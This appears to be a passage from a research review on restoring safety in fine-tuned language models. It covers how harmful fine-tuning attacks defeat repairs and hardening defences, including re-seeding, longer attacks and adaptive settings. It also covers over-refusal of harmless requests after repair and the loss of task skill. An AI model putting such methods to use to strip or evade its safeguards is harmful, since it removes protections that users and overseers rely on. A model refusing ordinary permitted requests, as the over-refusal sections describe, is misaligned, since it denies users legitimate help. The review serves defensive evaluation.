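A plot of harmfulness over the course of training gives more information than the single number *N*. *HARC* (2026) includes such a plot for Llama-3.1-8B, with a measurement every 20 steps. The paper's own hardening defence, which ties a model's internal representation of harm to its refusals, lost its protection after about 160 harmful examples and lasted no longer than ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers, gave partial protection until about 400 examples. A third defence, RepBend, kept the ASR at zero throughout, but only because the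 model already refused nearly everything.

*HARC* attributes its quick loss of safety to how narrowly it changes the model. The method shifts only a small region of the model's internal activations, which limits side effects but also means an attacker needs to disturb only that region. Other repairs that aim for a small, precise change could have the same weakness.

The plot should also include capability. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much capability a model could lose, some attacks produced models that scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to give anyone practical help.

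### The closest thing to a direct test

Very few studies remove a model's safety, restore it and then remove it again. In the clearest example, *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of attack and repair. Each attack used the same 390 harmful questions, and each repair used 950 examples from a public safety dataset. Both used ORPO, which trains a model to imitate a preferred answer and makes a rejected one less likely. The preferred answers were harmful in the attacks and safe in the repairs.

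Both the attacks and the repairs became slightly less effective from round to round, and general ability declined modestly. With a second safety dataset of 500 examples, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the share barely moved from about 77% after either an attack or a repair. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the same questions.

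Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the model with the attack's own data, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This was the most effective repair, but unsafe answers after each repair still became more common over the rounds.

The repaired model did not become more harmful with each new attack, which is mildly good news about durability. However, the experiment did not measure how few examples it takes to undo the repair. Every attack in the five rounds used all 390 examples, so a repaired model that could be broken with only five would have produced the same results. In a separate test with LoRA, just 13 examples made the original Llama 3.1 much less safe. The repairs also used far more data than the cheap methods do.

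The results are more worrying for a provider that plans to repair the model after every update, because the repairs became less effective. The provider could avoid stacking updates and repairs by going back to the original model each time, training it on all of the customer's data so far and repairing it once. That would take more computing and still needs testing.

### Why hardening defences are only indirect evidence

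Far more research exists on hardening defences, which developers apply before release. These studies test the same attack that a repaired model would face, which is further training on harmful examples. If methods built to resist this attack usually fail, a repair that was not designed to resist it is unlikely to do better.

These results may not fully apply to repairs. A hardened model has usually never learned the harmful behaviour, while a repaired one often has, so the repaired model could be easier to break than these results suggest. A repair only has to restore the original model's resistance, which was often low, so a hardening defence can miss its own target and still leave a model more resistant than a successful repair would. Most hardening studies also use deliberately harmful data, so they provide little evidence about customers who train on harmless data.

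### How a change of random seed overturned earlier results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) make the main criticism of durability claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-examined two hardening defences, using the developers' released models. RepNoise pushes a model's internal response to harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and its developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

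The original RepNoise test always presented the harmful examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. The published result was within the range of the new ones, so it was real but happened to favour the defence.

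The researchers tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge about biological weapons that TAR was supposed to have removed. The defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. In each of three attacks from the original paper, the best of five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the level before the defence. Part of TAR's apparent strength came from instability at the start of the attacker's training, and modest changes to the training settings removed that instability. Training on biology text that the defence was meant to leave alone also recovered much of the knowledge.

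If a fine-tuning attack breaks a repaired model's safety in 30% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 70% of the time, and five independent runs will all miss it about 17% of the time. Testing the repair therefore requires several seeds and more than one set of training settings.

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security, and the two call for different summaries of those runs. The average result and its spread are the most informative for customers with harmless data, while the worst result matters for a deliberate attacker, who can repeat the training and keep the most harmful model. Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe, which may certify that an expert with common tools will need more than 15 minutes to open it. A claim about a repair should likewise specify the attack and the amount of training that the model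 withstood.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested an even simpler change, which was to carry on with the same attack. They reviewed 15 hardening defences and found that each one prepares the model for a limited attacker. One common type trains the model to stay safe under any small change *δ* from a bounded set:

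$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

Another simulates a short attack that produces weights *θ*′, and penalises harmful behaviour there:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$$

Here *L*<sub>align</sub> is the ordinary loss for safety and usefulness, and *R* is the penalty. An attacker who trains longer can move the weights outside the bounded set, or well past the end of the simulated attack, where we have no reason to expect the defence to work.

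To test this, they applied six defences to Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr, then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs with one seed each. The attacker trained on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (complete passes through the data), or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during training, the researchers measured capability on 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness on 1,000 requests not included in the training data. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer to these requests from 0 to 1 according to how useful it was for the harmful request.

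All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. Because even a small rise counts here, comparing the defended models with undefended ones under the same attack is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the rise much.

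The results were less uniform for capability, as four of the runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
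| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, capability fell to near the level of guessing, so the attacker gained little of use. VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern, since harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. However, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version.

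Zloczower and colleagues caution that their attacks stopped at three epochs, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr under a longer attack. They also used one harmful dataset and varied only the length of training. The results therefore probably understate what an attacker who adapted the method to each defence could achieve.

Searching for better attack settings makes a difference. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 with a hardening defence, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Even with that limit, the most harmful attack on every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training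 steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outside researchers test them.

### One number for a whole curve

Curves are hard to compare across many models, so Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, condense each one into a tamper resistance integral:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

*S*(*t*) is safety after *t* steps of the attack, *C*(*t*) is capability and *T* is the length of the attack. The product of *S*(*t*) and *C*(*t*) is high only while the model is both safe and useful. The published scores are all below 1 for attacks of 500 steps, so they must be averages, with the integral divided by *T*.

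Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout an attack, but the safety of each drops from 0.9 to 0.3, at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second. The average score is 0.47 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Both models would score the same on a test at the end of the attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed checked 11 models every 100 steps. They measured safety as the share of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and capability as average accuracy on three general tests. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence, ranked first with a score of 0.358. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which hardens a model by disturbing its internal activations, scored 0.321, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. The TAR model ranked last, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's ranking but 0.161 in its text.

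TAR's low score shows why the formula should include capability. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing among four options would give a safety score of 0.75, so the model answered fewer questions correctly than it would have by guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

The measure has weaknesses when used to rank different models. A model that never knew much hazardous biology gets a high safety score without resisting anything, which could help explain why a small model came first. Each test had only 100 questions, so a gap of 0.005 between two models is meaningless. The integral is better suited to comparing an original model with its repaired version, with *S*(*t*) set to one minus the ASR, because most repairs aim to restore refusal and do not remove knowledge. The curves should appear alongside the score, since a model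 that starts out very safe but loses that safety early can have the same integral as one that is mediocre throughout.

### A defence tested against adaptive attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a more hopeful result. Its hardening defence is called PATCHER, but it is unrelated to the backdoor repair of the same name. PATCHER responds to the problem of short simulated attacks by simulating longer ones. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, *δ*. It then trains the real model to minimise

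$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where *L*<sub>safe</sub> is the loss on safe answers and *α* is 0.5. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. PATCHER reuses each recorded attack for 1,000 training steps, which keeps the cost to about twice that of ordinary safety training, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

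In the main test, the attacker trained a small Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The developers also tried several adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the training method to get around the defence. The table gives the average ASR on three lists of harmful requests after each attack, for PATCHER and for a model with ordinary safety training.

| Attack by fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
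|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful data from a different source (Toxic-DPO) | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| A higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| A different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) against refusals, two settings | 46.8% and 40.7% | 44.6% and 42.1% |
| Brief unlearning of refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 28.1% |

PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in most of these tests, but its advantage was much smaller when the attack differed from the ones it had trained against. It made almost no difference against preference training, and after brief unlearning the PATCHER model was more harmful than the ordinarily trained one. The developers acknowledge that PATCHER remains vulnerable to some learning rates, optimisers and losses, and suggest simulating a wider range of attacks. It is therefore too strong to say that PATCHER "resists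 adaptive attacks".

The order of the attacker's data also mattered. PATCHER's attack success rate was 30.8% when the harmful examples came last and 21.9% when the maths problems came last. The rates for ordinary safety training were 44.5% and 30.2%. So harmless training can partly reverse recent harmful training, even though it weakens a model whose safety is intact.

The size of PATCHER's benefit also depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3-Max, the judge behind the main results, measured a 30-point gap in the main test between PATCHER and the model with ordinary safety training. Four other judges also favoured PATCHER on that test, but by only 3 to 6 points, because they found far fewer harmful answers from the model with ordinary safety training. A student checked 650 answers by hand and found 137 harmful, close to the 139 that Qwen3-Max had flagged. But the paper does not break those labels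 down by model, so they don't show which gap is more accurate.

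## Does the repaired model refuse harmless requests?

Some repairs make a model refuse many more harmless requests, while others barely change how many it refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure this difference, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Few restoration studies report over-refusal before and after the repair, so the effect is still unknown for many methods, including the one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot*.

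### Two models and 10,000 requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 1% of which are harmful. Model A answers 2% of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Model B answers no harmful requests and refuses 40% of the harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, out of 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,900 | 495 | 3,960 |
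| Total errors | 497 | 3,960 |

A refusal benchmark would rank B first because it gives two fewer harmful answers, but B also refuses 3,465 more harmless requests. B is therefore the better model only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 1,730 needless refusals. That may be true when the answer helps someone build a biological weapon, but hardly when it is an insult.

If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful and *r* is the over-refusal rate, the number of errors in *N* requests is

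$$N\,[\,h\cdot\mathrm{ASR}+(1-h)\,r\,]$$

With *h* at 1%, each extra percentage point of over-refusal adds 99 errors per 10,000 requests, and each extra point of ASR adds one.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn that an average refusal rate cannot separate appropriate from indiscriminate refusal, even when it covers seven sets of harmful requests, as in *SafeTune*, their software library for comparing repairs. In one of their tests, Llama-3.2-3B had an average refusal rate of 78.1% originally, 13.6% after fine-tuning on code and 99.1% after a repair that trained it away from harmful text. The repaired model overshot the original, as Mistral and Qwen did in *Safety at One Shot*. The library also scores responses to 1,320 harmless prompts separately, but the published comparison of repairs omits those scores, so it does not show whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests.

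### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, in ten types that include words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about violent historical events. It also has unsafe counterparts, which show whether a model has simply stopped refusing. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) introduces XSB, a larger set built on the same plan. One of its prompts asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and the unsafe version changes only the target. People mark each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

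OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts across ten categories of request that models often reject. It also has a hard subset of about 1,300 prompts that are difficult even for strong models, and it includes harmful prompts so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. Because the hard prompts were chosen for their difficulty, a 60% refusal rate on them does not mean that users would see 60% of their requests refused. The subset is more useful for comparing an original model with its repaired version.

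The XSB results show why models should be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3.9% of the safe prompts, fully or in part, but it also refused only 81.3% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused 90.9% of the unsafe prompts and about 27% of the safe ones (the paper's text gives 57%, which does not match its own breakdown by type). DeepSeek-R1 therefore ranks higher if only the safe prompts are used, and Qwen2-VL ranks higher if only the unsafe ones are.

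### What single messages leave out

XSTest and OR-Bench test each prompt on its own. In a conversation, earlier messages can make a request harmless, as when a player asks how to defeat an enemy with magic in a fantasy game. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 such scenarios, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 96% of the safe single-message prompts, but 70% of the scenario prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all 20.

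This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The models received the description of the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, they saw the current prompt and up to four of their own previous responses, so they could lose the explanation of why a request was harmless. Some of the late refusals may have been reasonable. A fairer test would show the models the whole conversation, as a chat service normally does, and include both the original and repaired models. Yuan and colleagues did not test any repaired models.

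### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse that request also links those phrases to refusal. The paper calls such phrases refusal triggers.

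To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. They kept a result only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. The training loss was

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}}\ell(x,\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\ell(x,\text{helpful answer})$$

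where *ℓ* is the usual loss on one example and *α* sets the weight on refusals. They started from an "uncensored" Llama 3, which answered most harmful requests, so the experiment resembles a restoration.

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone (*α* = 1), it refused all of the triggers and 96.4% of the least similar rewordings. With *α* at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of the least similar rewordings. Refusal therefore spread well beyond the training examples, but was less frequent for prompts that were less similar to them.

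Xue and colleagues also compared the internal activations that everyday requests and triggers produced in a Llama 2 model. The requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were. This is weaker evidence than the rewording experiment, which changes the similarity deliberately, because a request that sounds dangerous might be close to the triggers and get refused for some other reason. However, dropping details from a request in the rewording experiment may also make it sound less suspicious.

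Many cheap repairs also train on refusals alone, though the one-example repair does so for only ten small updates.

### Training on the triggers themselves

The proposed remedy is to train the model on the triggers as harmless examples, each paired with a helpful answer. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They tried both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for acceptable responses.

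| Training of the uncensored Llama 3 | ASR on HEx-PHI | SQL questions refused | Everyday requests refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with Alpaca | 0.0% | 99.1% | 57.2% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning, with triggers | 2.1% | 5.4% | 21.1% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 98.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with triggers | 9.7% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 57.1% |

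Fine-tuning with Alpaca produced an extreme version of model B, with a perfect ASR but refusals to almost every database question. Any test of the skill would catch that. Over-refusal is harder to spot in the model trained by reinforcement learning with Alpaca, which answered nearly all the SQL questions and everyday requests but refused almost every hard prompt in OR-Bench. A repaired model with the same fault could pass its task test.

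The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it, and they raised ASR somewhat. According to the paper's text, refusals after fine-tuning with triggers were below the starting level, but its figures show them well above it. The starting model is also unusually permissive, so a comparison with the ordinary Llama 3 would show how much of the remaining refusal is excessive. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, which is unreliable, but errors from this method can hardly explain differences this large.

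The remedy would be easy to add to the repair by pairing each refusal with a harmless request in nearly the same words. The wording has to be close, because when Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with their least similar rewordings, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, while the attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

### How much correction is too much

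Over-refusal also depends on the strength of the repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues varied this strength in the version of their method that edits the weights directly. For each weight matrix, the edit is

$$\Delta\theta=-c\,\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where *c* is the correction strength and *η* is the learning rate. The sum covers the *k* largest components of the gradient from a safety example, with sizes *σ*ᵢ and directions *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on SQL data with 100 harmful examples.

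The attack success rate stayed fairly high at low strengths, then fell sharply above 0.8 and settled near zero. Above 1.2, the SQL score dropped quickly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model refusing many harmless requests. They recommend a strength between 1.0 and 1.2.

These figures apply only to the weight-projection variant, whereas the main results come from brief training on one example. Even for this variant, a strength of 1.2 is not a safe limit, because Zhang and colleagues noticed the over-refusal only through the SQL score. The reinforcement learning results above show that a model can answer SQL questions normally while refusing nearly every borderline request, so the excess refusals may begin at a lower strength. Plotting refusals of borderline requests alongside the ASR and the task score would show where they begin.

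### What repairs did to over-refusal

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) gives the most complete before-and-after figures. Its repair method uses no safety examples. It splits the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into components and deletes the small ones, on the theory that the large components carry the new skill and the rest is mostly noise. Abro and Tahir tested Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B after training on common-sense puzzles (Winogrande), factual questions (WikiQA) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table shows the percentage of requests that the original, fine-tuned and repaired models refused, in that order.

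| Model and task | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmful HarmBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 |
| Llama, MedQA | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 |

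In five of the six cases, the repaired model refused fewer safe prompts than the original. For Llama, fine-tuning had reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts, and the repair partly restored both. The repair had mostly returned the model towards its earlier behaviour, but someone who compared only the fine-tuned and repaired models would conclude that it caused over-refusal. Many of the differences are small, and a single prompt changes the rate by 0.4 points.

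The effect is much larger for Qwen on WikiQA, where fine-tuning made the model refuse every harmful request and 39 of the 250 safe ones. The repair cut the refusals of safe requests to ten. Judged by ASR alone, the fine-tuned model would have looked like the best of the three.

Chhabra and colleagues also report only a small increase in refusals with their method, SPECTRA, which writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. They gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions before and after the repair and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Refusals rose by 0.2 points on average and by 1.3 points in the worst case, a finance model based on Gemma 2. In their own comparison on the same models, refusals rose by an average of 15.0 points with SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with those of a safer model, and by 94.0 points with ActAdd, which adds a refusal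 direction to the activations.

SPECTRA limits over-refusal by making the strength of the correction depend on the prompt. It changes a layer's output *h* to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

where *r* is the refusal direction, *α* is now the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of *h* that lies in directions active on harmful prompts. For an ordinary prompt, the term in brackets should be close to zero. A harmless question that sounds dangerous may fall somewhere in between. Chhabra and colleagues checked how selective this mechanism is by comparing clearly harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions, so neither that check nor their refusal test covers the borderline cases. Their test also gives the change from the fine-tuned model, with no comparison to the original.

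*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) also reports favourable XSTest results for a hardening defence. Its protected model, SEAM, refused fewer safe prompts than the unprotected model. Further fine-tuning reduced these refusals again, while refusals of unsafe prompts stayed high. But that fine-tuning used 2,000 OR-Bench prompts with answers, so it trained the model directly to answer sensitive but harmless questions.

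### Harmless questions from the new field

A general benchmark can miss over-refusal in the customer's field. A coding assistant has to explain how to kill a stuck process, test one's own login page for weaknesses and block an SQL injection attack. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are risky in safety training but ordinary in database work. The one-example repair teaches a model to refuse a question about getting around security checks. If the trigger explanation is right, needless refusals after that repair are most likely on legitimate security questions.

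General and specialised safety tests can give very different results. Seth and colleagues found such a gap, though in harmful answers rather than over-refusal, when they trained a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions. The model's refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a lending decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original level, so it would have looked complete on the general test alone, but 91.7% of the lending answers were still biased.

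Testers can build a specialised set the way XSTest was built, by collecting real questions from the field that touch on something risky, writing a harmful counterpart to each, and having a practitioner confirm which questions are harmless. The set should also include sanitised versions of the repair's own training examples, because the trigger study suggests that these are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Testers should count partial refusals separately, because a security answer that omits the essential step is of little use to a programmer. With separate samples of about 600 questions per model, a test would detect a rise in over-refusal from 2% to 5% about 80% of the time. Giving every model the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

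## Is the new skill still there?

The new skill usually survives the safety repair, as far as published tests can show. In *Safety at One Shot*, the repaired Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen models kept at least 98% of the improvement from fine-tuning on all three tasks. But most tests of the skill use short questions from the same dataset as the training examples, and wrong answers can get a full score on some metrics. Other studies have found repairs that removed most or all of the new skill.

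### The retention ratio

A stable task score means little unless fine-tuning had raised it in the first place. The retention ratio therefore measures the share of the improvement that remains after the repair:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{repaired}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}}-S_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *S* is each model's score on the task. A ratio of 100% means the repaired model kept the whole improvement, 0% means it scores the same as the original model, and a negative ratio means it scores lower than the original.

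In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model's score rose from 28.5% to 51.5%, and after the one-example repair it was 51.2%. The model therefore kept (51.2 − 28.5) / (51.5 − 28.5), or 98.7%, of its gain.

The share of the improvement that remains after repair is less informative when fine-tuning added little. The repair lowered the SQL score by 0.2 points for both GPT-4.1 and a Llama 3.1 model trained on SQL data mixed with harmful examples. Llama had gained 70.9 points, so it kept 99.7% of its improvement. GPT-4.1 had gained only 2.5 points, so it kept 92%.

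The ratio is misleading if fine-tuning *lowered* the score. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, it solved 55% of the test problems, and after the TRACE repair it solved 54%. In two other studies, the original model solved 75% to 77%. If it would have scored 76% in Li and colleagues' test, then fine-tuning lowered its score by 21 points and the repair lowered it by one more. The formula would give a retention ratio of 105%, even though the repair made the model slightly worse. Testers should calculate the ratio only where fine-tuning clearly improved the score, and should publish the original, fine-tuned and repaired scores beside it.

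### How precise are the scores?

In *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1's maths score from 76.7% to 84.9%. The score was the same after the repair, so the measured share of the gain retained was 100%. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point. If the fine-tuned and repaired models had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would be about 2.7 points either way. That is a third of the 8.2-point gain, so the true share retained could be from 67% to 133%.

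As with refusal benchmarks, a paired comparison, which counts only the questions on which the two models disagree, is much more precise. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the fine-tuned model gets right, *c* the number that only the repaired model gets right, and *n* the total. Then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose each of the two Llama models correctly answered 20 questions that the other got wrong. The standard error would be 0.48 points, and the interval for the ratio would narrow to 89–111%.

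Even with a paired test, it is hard to show that a repair preserved almost all of the new skill. Five per cent of Llama's gain is 0.4 points. At the same rate of disagreement, ruling out a loss of that size would take about 4,900 questions, nearly four times as many as GSM8K has. A smaller test that finds no significant difference does not show that the skill is intact.

The problem is worse on short tests. Latif and colleagues checked their repair of VibeThinker-3B on 200 maths problems, so each problem was worth half a point. The model solved 186 before the repair and 185 after it. If the two versions disagreed on nine problems, the interval would run from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The model they trained with GRPO solved 176, ten fewer than the unrepaired model. How strongly this suggests a real loss also depends on the disagreements. Losing 15 problems and gaining five would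 be unlikely to happen by chance (*p* ≈ 0.04), while losing 20 and gaining ten would be less convincing (*p* ≈ 0.10). Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they tested reasoning on only one maths benchmark.

### What the SQL score measures

The largest improvement in *Safety at One Shot* is Llama 2's score for writing database queries, which rose from 14.9 to 99.4 and stayed at 99.4 after the repair. In its usual form, ROUGE-1, the word-overlap metric behind these scores, is

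$$F=\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where *m* is the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common, and *a* and *b* are now their lengths. Suppose the reference is `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE age > 30`, which has seven words if symbols don't count. A model that writes exactly this query and adds 50 other words of explanation scores 14/64, or 22%. A model that writes only the query but with `<` in place of `>` returns the wrong people, yet common versions of ROUGE ignore punctuation and would give it 100%.

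Much of Llama 2's gain may therefore come from learning to give the query and nothing else. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not separate format from skill, but their scores for the original models support it. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were fairly close in maths (76.7% and 70.6%) but scored 26.4 and 78.3 on the SQL task, a gap that is hard to explain by ability alone. If the inference is right, a retention ratio of 100% shows mainly that the repaired model still answers in the right format.

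A better baseline is the original model with a few example answers in its prompt, so that it can follow the expected format without any training. Any advantage the fine-tuned model still has is more likely to come from skill.

Word overlap has a similar weakness for chat summaries, the other task that Zhang and colleagues scored with ROUGE-1. "Anna lent Tom her car" and "Tom lent Anna her car" contain the same words, so either would get a perfect score if the other were the reference summary.

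Li and colleagues scored SQL more strictly, by parsing each query and comparing its structure with the reference. They also re-ran the one-example repair, and the fine-tuned Llama 3.1's SQL score fell from 81% to 19%. In the other 11 combinations of model and training data, the repair changed the task score by at most one point.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. The repaired model may have started adding a sentence before the query, which would stop the output from parsing, or it may have refused some database questions. The drop may also have come from one bad run, because the same repair lowered the score by only one point when the SQL data included harmful examples. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably reveal the cause. Until someone does, this result is a reason to doubt that the one-example repair is always harmless to the skill.

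### Why an unchanged MMLU score proves little

An unchanged score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, probably does not show that the new skill survived a repair, though it is often cited as evidence that the repair did no harm. In *Safety at One Shot*, SQL training raised Llama 2's SQL score by 84.5 points, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 45.81% to 45.78%. The MMLU score after the repair was 45.76%, and it might have been about the same even if the repair had erased everything the model had learned about SQL.

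MMLU is useful for finding damage to the model as a whole. Li and colleagues used it to check the TRACE patch, and the overall score fell only from 68.30% to 67.97%. The science and technology subjects lost about one point and the humanities none. However, they applied the patch to the original model, so the result does not show what happens to general knowledge when the patch is combined with a customer's fine-tuning.

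### Costs that differ between customers

A company that sells fine-tuning has to repair many models, and an average score can hide serious damage to some of them. The table shows some of Li and colleagues' task scores, in per cent. "Mixed" means the customer's data also contained 500 harmful examples.

| Model and task | No repair | Safe LoRA | SafeDelta | One example | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
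| Llama, summaries | 51 | 40 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama, summaries (mixed) | 47 | 8 | 37 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama, SQL | 81 | 53 | 76 | 19 | 81 |
| Llama, maths | 55 | 39 | 71 | 56 | 54 |
| Llama, maths (mixed) | 40 | 33 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen, maths | 42 | 66 | 20 | 41 | 42 |
| Qwen, maths (mixed) | 59 | 67 | 78 | 58 | 57 |

SafeDelta lowers the four maths results by about six points on average, but the individual changes are +16, −38, −22 and +19. On Llama, it improved maths for a customer with clean data and nearly eliminated it for a customer with mixed data, whose model was left at 2%. Li and colleagues suggest that mixed data changes the weights more, so SafeDelta suppresses a larger part of the change and removes the skill along with the harm. That doesn't explain Qwen, where the pattern is reversed. A provider would need the worst result across many kinds of customer data, because one customer's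 improvement doesn't help another whose model has lost the skill.

As described earlier, a stronger RESTA repair made one customer's harmful model safer but ruined another customer's summaries. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's safety vector with the TRACE patch, safe answers at the strongest setting rose from 74.4% to 97.8%, and the summary score rose from 6.3% to 46.3%. So most of the skill loss under RESTA came from the particular vector it added, and adding a fixed change to the weights need not destroy the skill. The same substitution gave Safe LoRA no clear benefit.

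With TRACE, 99.7% of answers were safe and the summary score was 50.4%. Its effect on the task stayed within 1.6 points when customers trained for five to 30 passes. These are the best results in the comparison, though they come from the method's developers and cover two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

### Random noise as a repair

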